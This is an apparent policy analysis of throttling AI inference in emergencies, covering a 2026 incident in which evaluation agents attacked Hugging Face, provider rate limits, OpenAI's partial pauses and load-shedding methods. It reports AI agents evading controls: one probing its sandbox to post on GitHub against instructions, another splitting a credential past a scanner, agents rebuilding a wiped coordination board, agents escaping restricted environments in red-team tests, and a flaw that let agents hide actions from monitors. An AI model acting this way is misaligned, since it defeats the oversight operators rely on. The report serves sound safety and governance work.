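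The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the July 19 alert, so a throttle tied to that alert could not have slowed it, although the agents were still active on OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the evaluations within about a day of understanding what they were seeing. Most of the delay came earlier, when people had some of the evidence but did not see what it meant.

A throttle might still have helped on June 27. On-call staff considered stopping the evaluation and decided they didn't need to. If they had had an easy partial measure, such as running the evaluation with a tenth of the agents until somebody had read the message board, they might have used it. This is speculation, but a throttle looks most useful at this point in the incident, because the evidence justified some caution but was too weak to persuade staff to stop the evaluation.

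### What slowing does to different failures

Ma and Forzani, computer engineers at Princeton University, make the most direct claim for throttling in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They argue that an AI system with less hardware available must either take longer, which gives people time to investigate, or use a weaker model, which reduces the threat. Their evidence comes from simulated chips, where cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent (a later section explains how). An 80 percent reduction would lengthen ten doublings from 100 minutes to 340 in one of the two worked cases and to 140 in the other.

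The claim is sound for a fixed set of chips that are all under the throttle. If the throttle covers only some chips, the work could move to others and continue as fast and as capably as before. A weaker model is also less of a safeguard once a stronger one has found a method, because following a method is easier than inventing one. On July 11, one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's data, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds more then joined in. These agents ran on models of similar size, so the incident doesn't show that much weaker ones could have followed the method. Ma and Forzani leave detecting dangerous behavior to other researchers. Their throttle could act within a fraction of a second, but in July the warning signs went weeks without an effective response.

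Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental failures from deliberate ones, which he calls adversarial, and this distinction helps explain when extra time is valuable. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental failures because breaking the connection between the systems ends them. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start them when the restrictions end, so he wants responders to keep the restrictions in place until they have removed the threat.

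A throttle fits neither case perfectly, because it delays messages between systems without cutting them off. It would end an accidental cascade if the delay made the triggers expire. For example, if one agent acts only on alerts less than five minutes old and the throttle delays every alert by ten minutes, the chain stops. If the triggers don't expire, the chain continues more slowly until somebody disconnects it. Accidental cascades continue in the same way while people study them, so the time a throttle gains is likely to be useful.

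The July incident had features of both types. It looks like an accident because nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR's account suggests that they were trying to pass a test. But the agents also adapted to countermeasures. OpenAI's repairs after July 5 wiped the first message board and closed the routes it knew about. By July 8, one day after evaluations resumed, agents had built another board by a different method. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. In an unclear case, people may not know which type they are facing until they see how the system reacts, so it would be sensible to start with a fast automatic limit and prepare to escalate.

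### Patience, defenders and postponed halts

A throttle does little against a system with no deadline, which can work at a tenth of the speed or do nothing until the limit is lifted, much as a worm could stay under Williamson's limit of one new contact a second. This is a good reason not to rely on a throttle against an adversarial system. But each day the system waits gives investigators another chance to find it, if they are looking. Many agents also can't wait. The agents in July had limited budgets for their tasks, and some were close to the end of them. A throttle reduces the total work an agent can do if its run ends at a fixed time, but only spreads the same work over a longer period if the run ends after a fixed number of tokens. An operator who wants to limit harm should therefore keep the original end time.

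Defenders use AI as well, and a general throttle would slow them along with the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools with detecting the intrusion and says that AI agents analysed the attack log in hours, when this would usually have taken days. METR's investigators needed even more capacity. OpenAI first gave them a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, then raised it to 180 million and then 400 million so that they could get through more than a thousand very long transcripts in a few days.

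In the cycle-time model, slowing both sides helps only if generation takes up a larger share of the attackers' cycle than of the defenders' response. Suppose a 100-minute response consists of 60 minutes of human judgment and 40 minutes of AI analysis. If the AI runs at a tenth of its normal speed, the response takes 460 minutes. In that time, the mostly generating cascade doubles about 7 times, compared with 10 without the throttle, so the throttle still helps. The mostly waiting cascade doubles 24 times, so the throttle makes things much worse.

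A provider could exempt defenders from a throttle, but it would have to know who they are before the emergency. Defenders can also run their own model. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, so a throttle at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have affected that work. Smaller organizations may not have the hardware or staff to do the same, so they would depend more on an exemption.

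The remaining objection is that a throttle lets the people in charge act without accepting the consequences of a halt, and they may keep it in place after the evidence justifies stopping. The structure of AI companies could make this worse. In the companies' published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for expanding the use of a model but none for restricting it. They caution that companies may have such an authority internally without disclosing it.

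The events of June 27 suggest the opposite, since staff who had no partial measure available let the evaluation run at full speed. A halt can also take longer than expected. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it later found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A throttle across the whole service could limit the damage while staff look for every copy.

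The risk of delay is easier to control if the throttle has a time limit and ends in a halt unless someone makes the case for restoring service. The right limit depends on how fast the cascade is still growing. If responders will accept one more doubling, a tenfold throttle gives them 64 minutes in the mostly generating case and 19 in the mostly waiting one. If they can't tell which case they face, they should plan for the shorter time. If a single further action could cause unacceptable harm, they should halt the model at once instead of throttling it.

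## Rate limits, usage tiers and partial pauses at AI providers

Companies that sell access to AI models already limit how much each customer can use, and their software checks every request against those limits. In an emergency, a provider could start throttling a model by lowering the limits. But providers set them for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI says its limits are for preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. How well such limits would work as an emergency brake depends on how the software enforces them and how much use they don't cover.

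### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with a standard method called a token bucket, in which a token is a permit to use the service, not a piece of text. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of permits and refills at a constant rate. Under a limit on requests, each request uses one permit, and under a limit on text, each token of text uses one. If the bucket is empty, Anthropic refuses the request and the customer has to wait for the refill. A full bucket stops refilling, so a customer who has been idle for an hour can't save up an hour's allowance.

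Suppose the limit is 600 requests a minute. The bucket holds 600 permits and gains 10 a second. After a quiet period, the customer starts sending 50 requests a second.

| Seconds since start | Permits left | Requests served so far | Requests refused so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 900 | 600 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

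The bucket loses a net 40 permits a second and is empty after 15 seconds. After that, only 10 of every 50 requests get through. The customer still completes 1,200 requests in the first minute, twice the stated limit, because it started with a full bucket. It completes 600 in each later minute.

If the provider cuts the refill to one permit a second in an emergency but leaves the bucket full, the customer can still use 600 permits in about 12 seconds, or ten minutes' allowance at the new rate. The provider therefore has to shrink the bucket as well as slow the refill. Anthropic already uses small buckets in some cases, and says it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

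Limits on output are harder to enforce, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Anthropic counts output in real time, while OpenAI counts each request against the limit in advance, using the larger of the customer's maximum answer length and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a similar method for part of Amazon's AI service, which reserves the maximum and returns the unused part when the answer is complete. Counting in advance is safer for an emergency brake, because otherwise a thousand requests could start in the same second, all within the limit, and together run far past it.

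When Anthropic or OpenAI refuses a request because of a rate limit, the customer's software gets an error and often the number of seconds to wait. Both companies' programming libraries then retry the request automatically. OpenAI warns that nested retries multiply. If an agent program makes four attempts and the library makes four for each of those, one blocked request turns into 16. OpenAI counts failed requests toward the limit, so a program that keeps retrying uses up its allowance.

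### What the providers allow

Providers sort customers into usage tiers and move them up automatically as they spend more or build up a history. These were Anthropic's standard limits in late November 2026 for two of its leading models:

| | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, requests per minute | 4,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Opus 5.5, uncached input tokens per minute | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
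| Opus 5.5, output tokens per minute | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Fable 5.2, uncached input tokens per minute | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Fable 5.2, output tokens per minute | 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Spending per month | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Batch requests waiting in the queue | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Requests per minute to create hosted agents, sessions and environments | 300 | 300 | 300 |

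Batch requests are jobs that a customer submits in bulk and doesn't need immediately. New customers may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, and the largest customers negotiate their own limits on a Custom tier.

OpenAI has three paid tiers, called Build, Launch and Grow, and Google has three for its Gemini models. The table compares the highest tier with published limits at each company.

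| | Anthropic (Scale, Opus 5.5) | OpenAI (Grow, Astra) | Google (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 13,000 | 15,000 | Shown only in the customer's account |
| Tokens per minute | 10 million uncached input, 2 million output | 40 million, with no separate output limit | Input limit, shown only in the customer's account |
| Spending | $200,000 a month | $200,000 a month | $200 per 10 minutes, with a billing cap of $20,000 to $100,000 or more |
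| Sudden growth | Limited, threshold not published | About 50 percent per 15 minutes above 1 million input tokens a minute | None listed |
| Faster service | Separate limits for fast mode | Separate limits for Ultrafast mode | Priority service at 0.3 times the standard rate, within the overall limit |
| Batch queue | 500,000 requests | Limited by queued input tokens | 1 billion tokens for most text models |
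| Creating agent sessions | 300 requests a minute | None listed | None listed |

Google's spending limit is unusual because it covers ten minutes instead of a month. A Tier 1 customer can spend $10 in ten minutes, and at that pace would reach its $250 billing cap in just over four hours. Limits that customers set themselves react more slowly. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google warns of a delay of about ten minutes before a project's spending cap takes effect.

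The fast modes are a good first target for a throttle. Customers pay extra for more tokens per second in each stream, so turning these modes off would slow long chains of agent work without refusing anyone service. The fast modes have separate limits, so throttling only standard traffic would leave them running. Pausing the batch queue would also inconvenience few people, but the paused jobs would all still be waiting when the queue reopened.

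A provider would also have to freeze upgrades between tiers during an emergency, because customers could otherwise escape the throttle by paying to move up a tier. An OpenAI customer needs to have bought only $500 of credit in total to reach the Grow tier, which allows 40 times as many Astra tokens a minute as the Build tier. Google completes most upgrades within ten minutes.

Providers change their limits often, usually upward. Willison (2025) reported in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that in September 2025 OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic's highest tier then allowed 2 million input tokens a minute, and its lowest standard tier now has that limit for most models. OpenAI still had five paid tiers in late September 2026 and replaced them with three within two months. The old top tier required $1,000 in payments,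 and the new one requires $500. These changes show that a provider can reset the limits of a whole class of customers at once, and that an emergency plan written in fixed numbers would soon be out of date.

Many companies use Claude through a cloud reseller, which sets its own limits. Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, has two endpoints, or addresses, to which customers can send requests. One has separate quotas for input and output. The other has a combined quota and no request limit for some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. Output counts for more than input in the combined quota. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives a ratio of 15 to 1 for version 4.8 of the Claude models, so a 1,000-token answer uses 15,000 tokens of quota. A reseller could slow long answers in an emergency by raising the ratio.

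Resellers can also hold one account far below the standard limits. Ziva, a small software business, complained that Amazon allowed it 10 requests a minute to Claude Haiku 4.5 when the default was 10,000, and that it had tried four ways of appealing without success. This is one customer's side of a dispute, but it suggests that cutting a single account's limit a thousandfold is technically routine, and that a legitimate business may struggle to get the cut reversed.

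### How cached input raises the ceiling

Because Anthropic doesn't count cached input, the real ceiling on input is higher than the stated one:

real ceiling = stated limit ÷ (1 − cached share of input)

In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80 percent of its input in the cache can process 10 million. Agents resend their whole history with each request, so their cached share is often much higher. With 99 percent of input cached, the Scale tier's limit of 10 million would allow a billion tokens a minute.

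A customer would usually reach other limits before the output limit. If a Scale customer's requests to Opus 5.5 were all of the typical Ant Group size (70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens), the customer would reach the output limit at about 10,600 requests a minute. Those requests would contain about 745 million input tokens a minute, 74 times the stated input limit.

Lowering the input limit might therefore not slow such a customer. If each request adds 300 new tokens to the history, 10,600 requests use only about 3.2 million of the 10 million input tokens allowed, so the provider could halve the input limit with no effect. Halving the output limit would halve the number of requests. For agents, the useful limits to cut are those on output and requests.

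OpenAI's limits probably work differently for this kind of customer. The company estimates a request's size from its length in characters, so old history appears to count in full. At 70,000 tokens per request, OpenAI's stated limit of 40 million tokens a minute would allow only about 570 requests a minute, even though it is four times Anthropic's input limit.

### Limits on sudden growth

OpenAI's limit on how fast a customer's usage can grow is the commercial rule that comes closest to a brake on a cascade. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises it to increase usage by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A customer that increases usage too fast gets a "slow_down" error even if it is well within its other limits.

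At the advised pace, use doubles about every 26 minutes, so a customer would need about two and a quarter hours to go from 1 million tokens a minute to the Grow tier's 40 million. A cascade that doubled every 10 minutes would reach that level from the same start in 53 minutes. The rule would therefore give responders more than an extra hour, automatically and before anyone had decided there was an emergency.

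The protection is limited, though. OpenAI calls the 50 percent figure a rule of thumb, and the threshold varies with the model and traffic. The guidance covers only usage above a level that a small but dangerous group of agents might never reach. It also applies to each customer's growth separately, so a cascade spread over many customers could double without any one of them growing quickly.

### The compute shortage of 2026

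In the first months of 2026, demand from AI agents grew faster than the supply of chips, and several companies tightened their limits for ordinary users. Traffic through OpenAI's developer service rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

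Anthropic's rationing was the most visible. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* recounts that in late March, some of Claude's heaviest users posted screenshots showing they had reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limit faster at peak hours. It stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. To encourage users to move work to quieter times, the company also doubled usage limits outside peak hours until March 28, PYMNTS reports.

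Other companies made similar changes. On April 10, GitHub announced new caps for Copilot, its coding assistant, citing rapid growth and the number of simultaneous requests. Users who reached a cap had to wait or switch to another model. OpenAI began charging business users of Codex by the token and changed its cheaper Plus plan to favor many short sessions over a few intensive ones. Codex had about four million weekly users around that time. Windsurf, another coding tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas.

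These changes are good evidence that providers can restrict very large numbers of people within weeks, using only software and without new laws. Some of the methods would also work in an emergency. Lowering the default amount of thinking or sending easy questions to a smaller model reduces the tokens in each answer. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, told Scientific American that the companies seemed to prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everybody keep some access.

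In the same months, the Claude developer service had frequent outages, which The Decoder attributes to a shortage of capacity. They had been frequent since mid-February. Over the 90 days to April 8, the service was available 98.95 percent of the time, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99 percent that established cloud companies typically maintain, it would have been down for about 13 minutes. Because a shortage of capacity caused the outages, by The Decoder's account, they are better evidence of the danger of running without spare capacity than of the effects of rationing. A throttle that didn't affect the hardware would free capacity and might even have prevented some of the outages.

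Customers reacted by switching providers. The founder of Retool, a software platform, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages. Copilot's users could get around a cap by choosing another model. Such switching helps in a shortage because it spreads the load, but in an emergency a throttle at one company would send part of the risky work to its competitors.

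### OpenAI's partial pauses

OpenAI restricted its own use of its most capable models at least three times in 2026. It did so out of concern about what the models were doing, which makes these episodes closer to an emergency than the rationing was.

| Period | What OpenAI paused | How use resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Internal access to a model built for very long tasks | Limited access with new monitoring |
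| July and August | Inference with code or internet tools in research clusters, and two weeks of training on models meant for release | One workload at a time |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal inference on frontier models | After security tests, without internet access |

#### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest of these pauses. The model could work on a problem for days, and it kept trying at obstacles where older models had given up. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the task's own instructions mentioned GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like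 credential, so it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access some weeks before July 20.

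Pausing one session is a more precise brake than any rate limit, and it doesn't interrupt anyone else's work. Its weakness is that the user, who wants the task finished, decides whether to resume. The monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI published its account on the same day that it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and later acknowledged that it had not monitored all the inference and training that used tools.

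#### The pause after Hugging Face

After that discovery, OpenAI stopped inference on frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This was a kind of throttle, because it stopped the riskiest use and kept the rest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). As of August 18, many workloads involving Astra had still not met the new security standards.

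OpenAI also introduced a rule for when its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 would have needed a definite reason to do so.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something, so even under this rule the teams might not pause the activity until an hour after the detection. In an hour, a cascade that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold. An automatic tenfold throttle when the alert goes out would cover the half hour in which the teams are deciding, and would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20 percent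 of the inference it covers.

#### The September pause

On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Verge, describes a pause of all training, evaluation and inference with tools. This source is weak, but a later OpenAI statement supports it at least in part. According to the statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company restarted training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on October 1. The word "internal" suggests customers kept their access throughout.

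OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. It gave a fairly modest assurance, reporting that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from the monitors.

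The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified this.

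The pauses show that a leading company will stop part of its own inference at considerable cost, and can restart it selectively. In each case, though, OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. All three pauses were also responses to something the models had already done.

### What commercial limits leave out

Providers' published limits apply to customers, but the incidents at OpenAI involved the company's own agents. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor in its research organization. In its account of the August safeguards, OpenAI describes isolation, monitoring and pauses, but no standing limit on how many tokens or agents a research team may use. The company can set such a limit, since it gave METR's investigators one in tokens per minute and raised it twice. A standing limit for each internal project that could be exceeded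 only with a second person's approval would be a modest extension of what already exists.

Another gap is that the largest customers, where throttling would save the most tokens, may be the hardest to slow without preparation. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spending cap, and its customers arrange their limits with an account team. Google and OpenAI also make special arrangements for heavy users, and OpenAI sells some of them reserved capacity. Providers are freer to throttle ordinary customers because Anthropic describes its standard limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and Google does not guarantee its limits either. A customer that has paid for predictable capacity would have a stronger complaint. An emergency clause in large customers' contracts would settle in advance whether the provider can throttle them.

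Customers can use a cloud platform's quota in addition to the AI provider's own. AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide, lists a default of 200,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5 on one Bedrock endpoint. Anthropic's own limit for Scale customers is 800,000, so a Scale customer with a Bedrock account would have 25 percent more, and Amazon can raise the default on request. Google's cloud service for businesses has a system limit of 30,000 requests a minute for each model in each region, according to Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo*, so using several regions multiplies the allowance. If Anthropic cut its limits, Amazon's quotas would stay the same until Amazon changed them. A provider and its resellers would need an agreed procedure for lowering all their limits together.

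The most serious gap is that these limits cap each customer's use but not the total. Many customers use much less than they are allowed, so cutting every limit by some percentage reduces total use by a smaller percentage. Suppose a model has 100 customers, each with a limit of 2 million output tokens a minute. Ninety of them use 100,000 each and ten use 1.6 million each, for a total of 25 million. Halving every limit reduces the total by only 24 percent. Cutting every limit by 90 percent reduces it by 56 percent, all of it from the ten heavy users. To reach a chosen total, the provider would have to base each customer's limit on its recent use or apply one shared rate limit to the whole model. A shared limit is simple to build but needs a rule for dividing capacity among customers when there isn't enough for everyone.

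The spring rationing only partly shows how such a cut would go. The companies introduced their changes over several weeks and mostly aimed them at heavy users, whereas an emergency cut might have to reach every customer in minutes. A provider could test this by halving one model's total output for ten minutes on a quiet night, with notice to customers. The test would show how long the cut took to reach every endpoint and reseller, how far total output fell, how much traffic retries added and which customers' systems failed.

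## Shedding low-priority requests under a capacity cut

When a service has less capacity than its customers want, the provider has to decide whose work should continue, and lowering each customer's limit doesn't do that. Large internet companies use load shedding, deliberately refusing some requests so the system can keep serving the rest. Mendiratta and Fedorka, in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, distinguish it from rate limiting because it starts only when total demand exceeds capacity. In an AI emergency, the provider would cause the shortage by cutting capacity, but it could use the same methods.

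### Refusing work early

The basic tool is admission control, a check that accepts or refuses a request before the compute-intensive work begins. Refusing a request usually takes much less work than serving it. In an example from Mendiratta and Fedorka, a group of servers handles 130 requests a second and can refuse another 120 without slowing the ones it accepts. Above 250 incoming requests a second, the number it serves falls gradually.

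A queue absorbs short bursts, but if demand stays above capacity, the queue fills up and adds delay. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, describes a server whose queue holds ten times as many requests as the server can process at once. If each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, one that joins a full queue finishes after 1.1 seconds. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue that holds at most half as many requests as the server can process at once.

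Waiting also wastes work, because users and programs give up. If a program stops listening after ten seconds and its request spends eleven in the queue, the answer comes too late to be used. Services therefore pass a deadline along with each request. In Google's example, the first server sets a 30-second deadline and uses 7 seconds, so the second has 23. The second uses 4, which leaves 19 for the third. Any server in the chain can drop a request once its deadline has passed.

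The server also needs a good measure of overload. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, uses the average time that requests wait before processing starts. In *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) set the threshold at 20 milliseconds for tasks that time out after 500 milliseconds. When they used total response time instead, the system began refusing requests at 630 a second, although it could handle about 750. Response time would be an even worse measure for a language model, since a response may take longer only because it contains more text.

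### Criticality tags

Once a server has to refuse something, it needs to know what matters least. A criticality tag is a label on each request that gives its importance. Google's *Handling Overload* describes the four levels that the company uses internally:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Failure has a serious effect that users can see |
| CRITICAL | Failure affects users, perhaps less severely; the default for live services |
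| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Some refusals are acceptable; the default for batch jobs, which can retry minutes or hours later |
| SHEDDABLE | Frequent refusals and occasional complete unavailability are acceptable |

When a customer runs out of quota, a server rejects requests at one priority level only if it is already rejecting all requests at lower levels. If a request triggers requests to other services, those get the same priority tag by default, so requests deep inside the system still carry the importance of the original task.

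WeChat's experience shows why the requests of one task should succeed or fail together. If an overloaded service refuses half its requests at random, a task that needs it twice succeeds only a quarter of the time, and the work on the failed tasks is wasted. The problem is worse for agents, which often make many calls per task. The median coding session in the logs of Zhu and colleagues had about 16 model calls. With 10 percent of calls refused at random and no retries, only 19 percent of such sessions would finish. A session with the average number of calls, 84, would finish about once in 7,000 attempts.

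WeChat's system, DAGOR, gives every request two priorities. The first depends on what the user is doing, so logging in comes first and payments come before messages. The second depends on a hash of the user's ID, so that if the system must refuse some messages, it refuses all the messages of some users. The hash changes every hour so that the same users aren't always refused. Every second, or every 2,000 requests if that comes sooner, an overloaded server lowers the number of requests it admits by 5 percent. It also includes its current priority cutoff in each response so that other servers stop sending requests it would refuse.

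Zhou and colleagues tested DAGOR on a mock WeChat service running on three servers. For tasks that called the overloaded service twice, DAGOR's success rate was close to the theoretical maximum and about 50 percent higher than those of two older methods, CoDel and SEDA. Its lead grew when tasks needed three or four calls. An AI provider could use the same approach, but changing the favored accounts every hour would interrupt agent sessions that last longer than that. Rotating less often would protect those sessions but leave the other accounts without service for longer.

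The best evidence from a real incident comes from Netflix. Its apps send a request when a viewer presses play, but also fetch data in advance for titles a viewer might choose. If the advance requests fail, playback starts a little later. *Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that after an outage ended, advance requests from Android devices jumped to 12 times their usual rate. At one point Netflix was refusing more than half of all requests. The success rate for advance requests fell as low as 20 percent, but it stayed above 99.4 percent for requests from viewers who had pressed play.

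Netflix could drop about half of its playback requests without users noticing. During a popular live event, the extra requests came from people pressing play, so it had to refuse some of those too. AI providers' closest equivalent is batch work, and a deep capacity cut would quickly leave none to shed.

Netflix first shed load only at the gateway, then moved the decision into individual services, partly because many low-priority requests came from internal jobs that never passed through the gateway (InfoQ, 2025). AI companies have the same gap if their own research agents bypass the system that handles customer requests.

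### Throttling at the client

Even cheap refusals add up, and a server can become so busy refusing requests that it has little time for anything else. Google therefore has client programs refuse some of their own requests before sending them. Each client remembers how many requests it tried to make in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then drops new requests at random with this probability:

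rejection probability = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

With K = 2, 1,000 requests and 300 accepts, the client drops each new request with probability (1,000 − 600) / 1,001, or about 40 percent. It sends about 600 of its next 1,000 requests, and if capacity hasn't changed, the server accepts 300 and refuses 300. If the server accepts at least half of the requests, the client drops none.

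With K = 1.1, the same client drops about 67 percent of its requests and the server refuses only about 30 requests. Google usually prefers K = 2 despite the extra refusals, because clients that keep trying find out sooner when capacity returns. The lower value makes more sense if refusing a request uses almost as many resources as serving it.

An AI provider could put this rule in its programming libraries, as it already does with automatic retries. Honest customers' software would then reduce its own traffic during a throttle. An attacker could remove the rule, so the provider would still need to enforce its limits at the server.

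### Retry storms and outages that outlast their cause

A retry storm occurs when clients resend refused requests, adding to the load that caused the refusals. In Google's worked example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which return a second later with the next 10,100. It then refuses 200, then 300, and the excess keeps growing even though users are asking for no more than before. If three layers of a system each make four attempts, one user action can turn into 64 requests.

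Google limits each request to three attempts, which could still nearly triple the traffic. It also stops a client from retrying when retries reach 10 percent of the client's requests, which normally keeps traffic to about 1.1 times its original level. Netflix stops retrying low-priority requests first.

Some overloads continue after the extra demand ends. Suppose a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second, and its servers start crashing at 11,000. Lowering demand to 9,000 probably won't help, since the few servers still working have to take all of it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, demand has to fall to about 1,000 before the others can restart and stay up. AWS's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* also describes how retries can keep a service overloaded.

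A badly made throttle can cause this kind of outage. If a provider slows its chips but keeps accepting every request, the queue grows until answers arrive after the customers' software has stopped waiting. Engineers at Meta reproduced this with real model-serving software in *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026), sending one GPU about twice as many requests as it could handle. Without a limit on waiting requests, the GPU stayed busy, but the number of requests it completed in time fell to zero and never recovered. With a limit, that number stayed steady. A provider should therefore lower its admission limits before it slows or removes any chips.

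Lifting the throttle is risky too. The surge at Netflix came after the original outage ended, probably because phones had saved up failed requests. AI agents would add further load if the provider had switched off the machines that cache their history. The first request from each returning session would then need a full prefill of perhaps 70,000 tokens, the typical size at Ant Group. The provider should restore service in steps while the caches refill.

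Load-shedding code also needs regular use. Google warns that code paths nobody uses often don't work, and suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload. Netflix sends sudden bursts of traffic to test servers and stops all such tests if it detects any effect on customers.

### Applying this to language models

It is hard to shed language-model requests by how much computing they need, because the length of each answer isn't known in advance. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, tested how much a rough estimate would help. As congestion grows, their scheduler, which runs on the customer's side, first delays requests that need more computing, then refuses the longest ones. It never refuses short ones. In a simulation with heavy load and mixed traffic, 95 percent of short requests finished within 0.36 seconds when the scheduler had estimates of each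 request's length, compared with 2.07 seconds when it had no information about size.

The paper attributes the improvement to the individual estimates, but its results suggest that sorting requests into four size classes may be enough. With only the size classes, the figure was 0.42 seconds, and the scheduler completed 5.7 requests a second on time, compared with 3.9 when it used the estimates, though both rates varied a lot across the five runs. With either method, size is a poor substitute for importance. A rule that refuses long requests first would turn away a hospital's request to summarize a long patient record before it turned away a short, trivial question.

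Meta's system, which analyses social media posts and live video, doesn't estimate size. Novotny and colleagues report that it handles more than 300 million requests a day. In two of its main workloads, each replica processes up to 128 streams together and refuses any request that would bring its total above 140. Refused requests wait in a separate queue, ordered by priority. Every 15 seconds, a controller adjusts the sending rate based on the share of requests refused. It raises the rate by 3 percent if the share is at most 2 percent, and otherwise cuts it by 1, 15 or 50 percent, depending on how many were refused.

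This system went through something close to a severe capacity cut on three consecutive mornings, when the shared capacity that Meta used at an outside provider nearly disappeared and completed requests fell to a few percent of normal. The work waited in a queue, which emptied two to three hours after capacity returned. Three other workloads on the same system kept running at 98 to 99 percent of their usual rates. In the last three days of a four-day surge of bulk work, 99 percent of the most important items met their 30-minute goal, but only about half of the items in the two lowest groups met theirs. No user waits for any of these answers, so the results are weak evidence about chat, where a delay of hours amounts to a refusal.

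Meta's controller is also slow to find a new limit. After a 40 percent loss of capacity, it needs about 13 minutes to lower the sending rate to the new level. Under the same rules, a 60 percent loss would take about 15 minutes. The replicas' own limits protect them in the meantime. An operator who ordered the cut knows its size and can set the new rate immediately.

#### Memory and interrupted streams

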